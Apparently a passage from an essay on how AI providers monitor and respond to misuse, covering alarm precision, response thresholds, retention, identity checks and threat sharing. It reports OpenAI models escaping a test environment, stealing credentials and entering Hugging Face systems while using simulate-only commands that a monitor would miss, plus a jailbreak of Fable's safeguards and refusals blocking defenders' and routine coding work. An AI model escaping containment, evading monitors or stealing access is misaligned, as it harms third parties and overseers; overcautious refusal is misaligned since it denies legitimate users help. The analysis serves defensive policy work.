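Banks employ staff to review alerts, even though only about one alert in 25 leads to a report. An AI provider would probably have many more false alarms for each real case. Suppose it handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 65.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1.47% of the rest. Brown and colleagues measured these rates for their online monitor at its stricter setting. The monitor would raise about 66 true alarms and 14,700 false ones, so only about one alarm in 220 would be correct.

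These totals are only illustrative. Brown and colleagues measured recall per attack rather than per conversation, and about one in 100 conversations in their simulated traffic was harmful, rather than one in 10,000. But when only one in 10,000 is harmful, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations.

### Reviewing alarms a second time

A provider can have another reviewer, human or automated, check each alarm before acting on it. The share of confirmed alarms that are correct is then

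precision = π r₁ r₂ / (π r₁ r₂ + (1 − π) f₁ f₂)

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r₁ and f₁ are the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ are the shares of true and false alarms that the reviewer confirms.

The table assumes that the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms. The last column gives the staff time needed to investigate the remaining alarms at ten minutes each.

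| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Staff hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reviewer | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% | 2,461 |
| Reviewer clears 80% of false alarms | 59 | 2,940 | 2% | 500 |
| Reviewer clears 98% of false alarms | 59 | 294 | 17% | 59 |

The reviewer can't catch the 34 harmful conversations that the monitor missed, and it misses about seven more. It helps only if its mistakes differ from the monitor's. The 1.47% already includes a language-model judge's decisions, so a similar model might clear few of the remaining false alarms. A person who can find out who the customer is and what it does has better evidence.

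### Choosing a response

A provider can respond to an alarm without banning anyone. Let p be the chance that the alarm is correct, B the harm that a response prevents if the user is a misuser, and C its cost if the user is honest. The response is better than doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this rule to invented values of B and C, both measured in hours of people's time.

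| Response | Harm prevented (B) | Cost to an honest user (C) | Worth using when p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the reply for an extra check | 50 | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Ask for the user's purpose | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Check the user's identity | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Switch off risky features | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Ban the account | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Logging isn't in the table because it prevents nothing by itself. It makes the other responses possible later, and its main drawback is reduced privacy.

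With these figures, an unreviewed alarm (0.4%) justifies a delay, a question or an identity check, but not a ban. An alarm that has survived the better reviewer (17%) justifies any of the five responses. Even then, an identity check is better than a ban. It would save about 83 hours per alarm on average, while a ban would save about 68 because most of the banned users would be honest.

Asking users for their purpose is easy but offers weak protection, because misusers can lie, as the espionage group and many of the criminals in the Talos logs did. Switching off features or falling back to a weaker model lets honest users keep working, though less well. Banning the wrong person does a lot of harm, especially if the provider can't easily reverse the ban or if the account belongs to someone whose key was stolen.

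The rule also explains why providers block requests so readily in biology and cybersecurity. If B is very large, even a small chance of misuse justifies a response with large downsides. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

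The limit then became stricter for another reason. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, because Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, the new block prevents little harm. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding because both models were off the market.

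### When to act

The same choice arises within a single agent run. If a monitor stops the run early, it interrupts a lot of harmless work, and if it waits, it may be too late to undo the damage. Suppose 1,000 runs look suspicious at an early step and 20 of them are harmful. By the time an agent is about to do something irreversible, only 47 harmless runs still look suspicious, and afterwards only one does. Stopping a harmless run costs two hours. (All the figures are invented.)

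| When the monitor stops the run | Harm prevented in each harmful run | Harmless runs stopped | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the early step | 100 hours | 980 | 40 hours |
| Just before the irreversible action | 80 hours | 47 | 1,506 hours |
| Afterwards | 10 hours | 1 | 198 hours |

A provider can also combine responses, for example by asking a question at the early step and requiring a person's approval for the irreversible action. Like the harm window, this depends on someone deciding in advance which actions count as irreversible.

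An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how hard it can be to set a monitor's limits. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and were looking for answers to a hacking benchmark. They took about 17,600 actions over five days, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A Hugging Face employee noticed that whenever the models issued a destructive cloud command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A monitor that waited for real destruction would never have intervened, although the models had stolen credentials and entered several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

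Reuters reported that OpenAI only realised its models were responsible after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, three days after it had ended. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### How long to keep records

Linking requests over time requires storing them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that normally have zero-retention agreements, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. One reason is that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

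OpenAI also keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content excluded, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this option for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

A longer record can help a lot. Suppose a misuser asks for the three parts of a plan at random times over 90 days. The chance that all three fall within the same stretch of length w, written as a fraction of the 90 days, is

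3w² − 2w³

A 30-day record (w = 1/3) has a 26% chance of holding all three at once, and a 60-day record has a 74% chance. But the longer record doubles the private text the company stores about everyone else, and a patient misuser can wait longer between requests.

### Monitoring data that the provider doesn't hold

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model whose provider stores their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that these businesses would have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Some also handle legal files or drug-safety reports that only certain people may read.

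OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with systems that analyse many requests together while the customer controls the stored text. OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, when Anthropic still required 30 days of data retention for Fable (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

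The systems differ in who receives the alerts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert and can use both to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

Both arrangements make the second review harder for the provider. If only one alarm in 220 is correct, someone has to rule out the other 219, and an OpenAI employee who knows only that an alert was "severe" can't do that. The customer's staff can, and they are well placed to recognise a stolen key or a rogue employee. But if the customer itself is the misuser, its staff are the wrong people to investigate, and the alert also shows them what the monitor noticed. Storing each customer's records separately could also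 make it harder to find an attack that uses accounts at several organisations.

Anthropic accepted a gap in its own monitoring during the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero retention for internal work until the new system is ready for them. The classifiers that act on live requests still apply, but Anthropic itself argues that they can't detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. The company presumably judged that established businesses were unlikely to misuse the model and that it would lose some of them as customers without this exception.

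### European rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. A provider can argue that preventing misuse is a legitimate interest, but it has to weigh that interest against users' rights. The argument is stronger for keeping a suspicious conversation than for keeping everyone's conversations in case they matter later. Health information and some other sensitive data, which people often share with chatbots, have extra protection. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which could include some automatic bans.

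Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Europe must have one of its special retention arrangements, each of which limits either what OpenAI logs or who can read the data. Account data and usage statistics may still leave the region, so OpenAI could use some behaviour signals across regions even where it can't use the text that way.

### Identity and anonymous use

Knowing who is behind an account makes it easier to link activity and harder for banned users to return. It also discourages people with good reasons for anonymity, such as an employee who wants advice about reporting a crime at work or someone planning to leave a violent partner.

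Hashed identifiers only partly solve this problem. A company that has a list of email addresses can hash each one the same way and check which results match. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this, but if each customer uses its own secret, the provider can't match one person across customers.

A lack of identity checks can hurt honest users too. Export controls in June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Both became available again on July 1.

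A reasonable compromise is to ask users to identify themselves only when the danger justifies it. A service could require identification for working attack code, for example, but not for help with a cover letter. This compromise does little against plans made entirely of everyday requests, where linking accounts would help most.

### Defenders who get blocked

When Hugging Face began investigating the July attack, it submitted its log of the attacker's actions to commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes this to filters that can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused much of the work.

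Here the pieces of a harmless task looked harmful, which is the reverse of split-task misuse. If the filter had been given the context that the customer was investigating a break-in on its own systems, it could have allowed the work. More context can therefore reduce false alarms as well as help catch more misuse.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* used the case to argue that refusals slow defenders down but not attackers, and claimed that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its disclosure, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It also saw an advantage in running its own model, because the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

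Talos wants security teams to control their own limits. They could run a model themselves, rent private capacity, or automatically send refused requests to a less restricted model. Talos's most speculative proposal is that companies in one industry fund and govern a shared model. It acknowledges that the hardware is expensive and that every member would need the shared model at once in an industry-wide attack. A later Cisco Talos newsletter adds that teams should be able to remove particular safeguards temporarily when authorised.

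Talos doesn't measure how often refusals disrupt real investigations, and advises organisations to work out their own rate. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it is part of Cisco, which sells security products. Refusals can affect routine work as well as emergencies. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes Claude Code blocking a question about new configuration options in Git, a common programming tool.

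### Verified access

AI companies mainly respond by relaxing the limits for people who prove who they are. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still bars verified users from creating malware or stealing data.

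Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar scheme with three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
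| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | None |

Verification helps a provider estimate how likely a user is to be a criminal before the filter checks the request. Suppose 5% of unverified people who ask for a certain piece of attack code are criminals, compared with 0.1% of verified ones. With the 1% threshold from the table of responses, the provider would switch off the feature for unverified users and leave it on for verified users, even though their requests are identical.

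The programme also has drawbacks. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally requires participants to accept data retention, and warns that its safeguards will still sometimes block permitted work. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. Even a two-day review is slow during an attack that lasts five days, so defenders have to apply before they need help.

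Some honest defenders may never qualify for access. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them means a private company decides who gets the best defensive tools. OpenAI describes such central decisions as neither practical nor appropriate and hopes to rely on objective criteria, which someone would still have to choose.

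A verified account is also more valuable to steal. Anthropic therefore requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys every seven days, and plans to stop allowing keys in that tier from December 15, 2026. The seven-day limit would have interrupted the criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks, if the key's owner had been in the programme. Neither measure stops a verified employee from misusing the access.

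### Work spread over several companies

All these measures apply within one company. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes an attacker who used Claude for most of the break-in and data theft, and OpenAI's Codex for tasks such as researching criminal markets and reviewing reports. Codex refused some requests involving live targets. Anthropic had most of the evidence in this case, but a more careful attacker could divide the work so that neither company had enough.

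Strict limits also prevent less harm when misusers can switch to other models. If 80% of blocked misusers complete the task with another model, switching off a risky feature prevents 80 hours of harm in the earlier example instead of 400. Switching it off then makes sense only when p is above about 5%, not 1%. Talos argues that attackers already choose open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 because these refuse less. That weakens the case for blocking abilities that such models share, but not for blocking those that only the strongest models have.

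### Sharing threat data

The easiest information to share is how attacks work. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would cover how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

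This would help companies fix the same weakness sooner without exchanging customers' conversations. It wouldn't connect the parts of a task split between two companies, because neither part has to involve a jailbreak. To do that, the companies would need to match accounts, for example by comparing payment details or hashed email addresses. Cryptographic methods can limit what they learn to the details that match. Even so, each company would learn which of its customers also use the other, and matching would miss a misuser who gave each company different details.

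When a match works, the two companies' combined evidence can be much stronger than either company's alone, provided that each found its evidence independently. If the second company became suspicious only because the first shared its alarm, the two alarms count as one. A shared list could make one company's mistake look like confirmed misuse.

Wrongful bans would also do more harm if companies shared them. Someone wrongly banned by one company can usually go to another, but a shared ban could shut them out of all the leading models at once. After a successful appeal, every company that received the record would have to correct it.

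Sharing raises competition problems too, because the companies are rivals and their customer lists are commercially sensitive. Large providers could use common access rules to exclude a start-up that competes with them. In 2014, US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, but they were referring to technical data such as malware signatures, not decisions about whom to serve. Legal permission may also not be enough to get companies to share, since US banks have it yet mention sharing in few of their suspicious activity reports.

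No agreement between providers would cover an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. For hacking, the best remaining evidence often comes from the target, which receives every action of the attack regardless of which models produced it. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in this way, when its own AI-assisted system connected separate warning signs. When someone plans a biological attack with an open-weight model, the victims receive no such evidence until the attack has happened.
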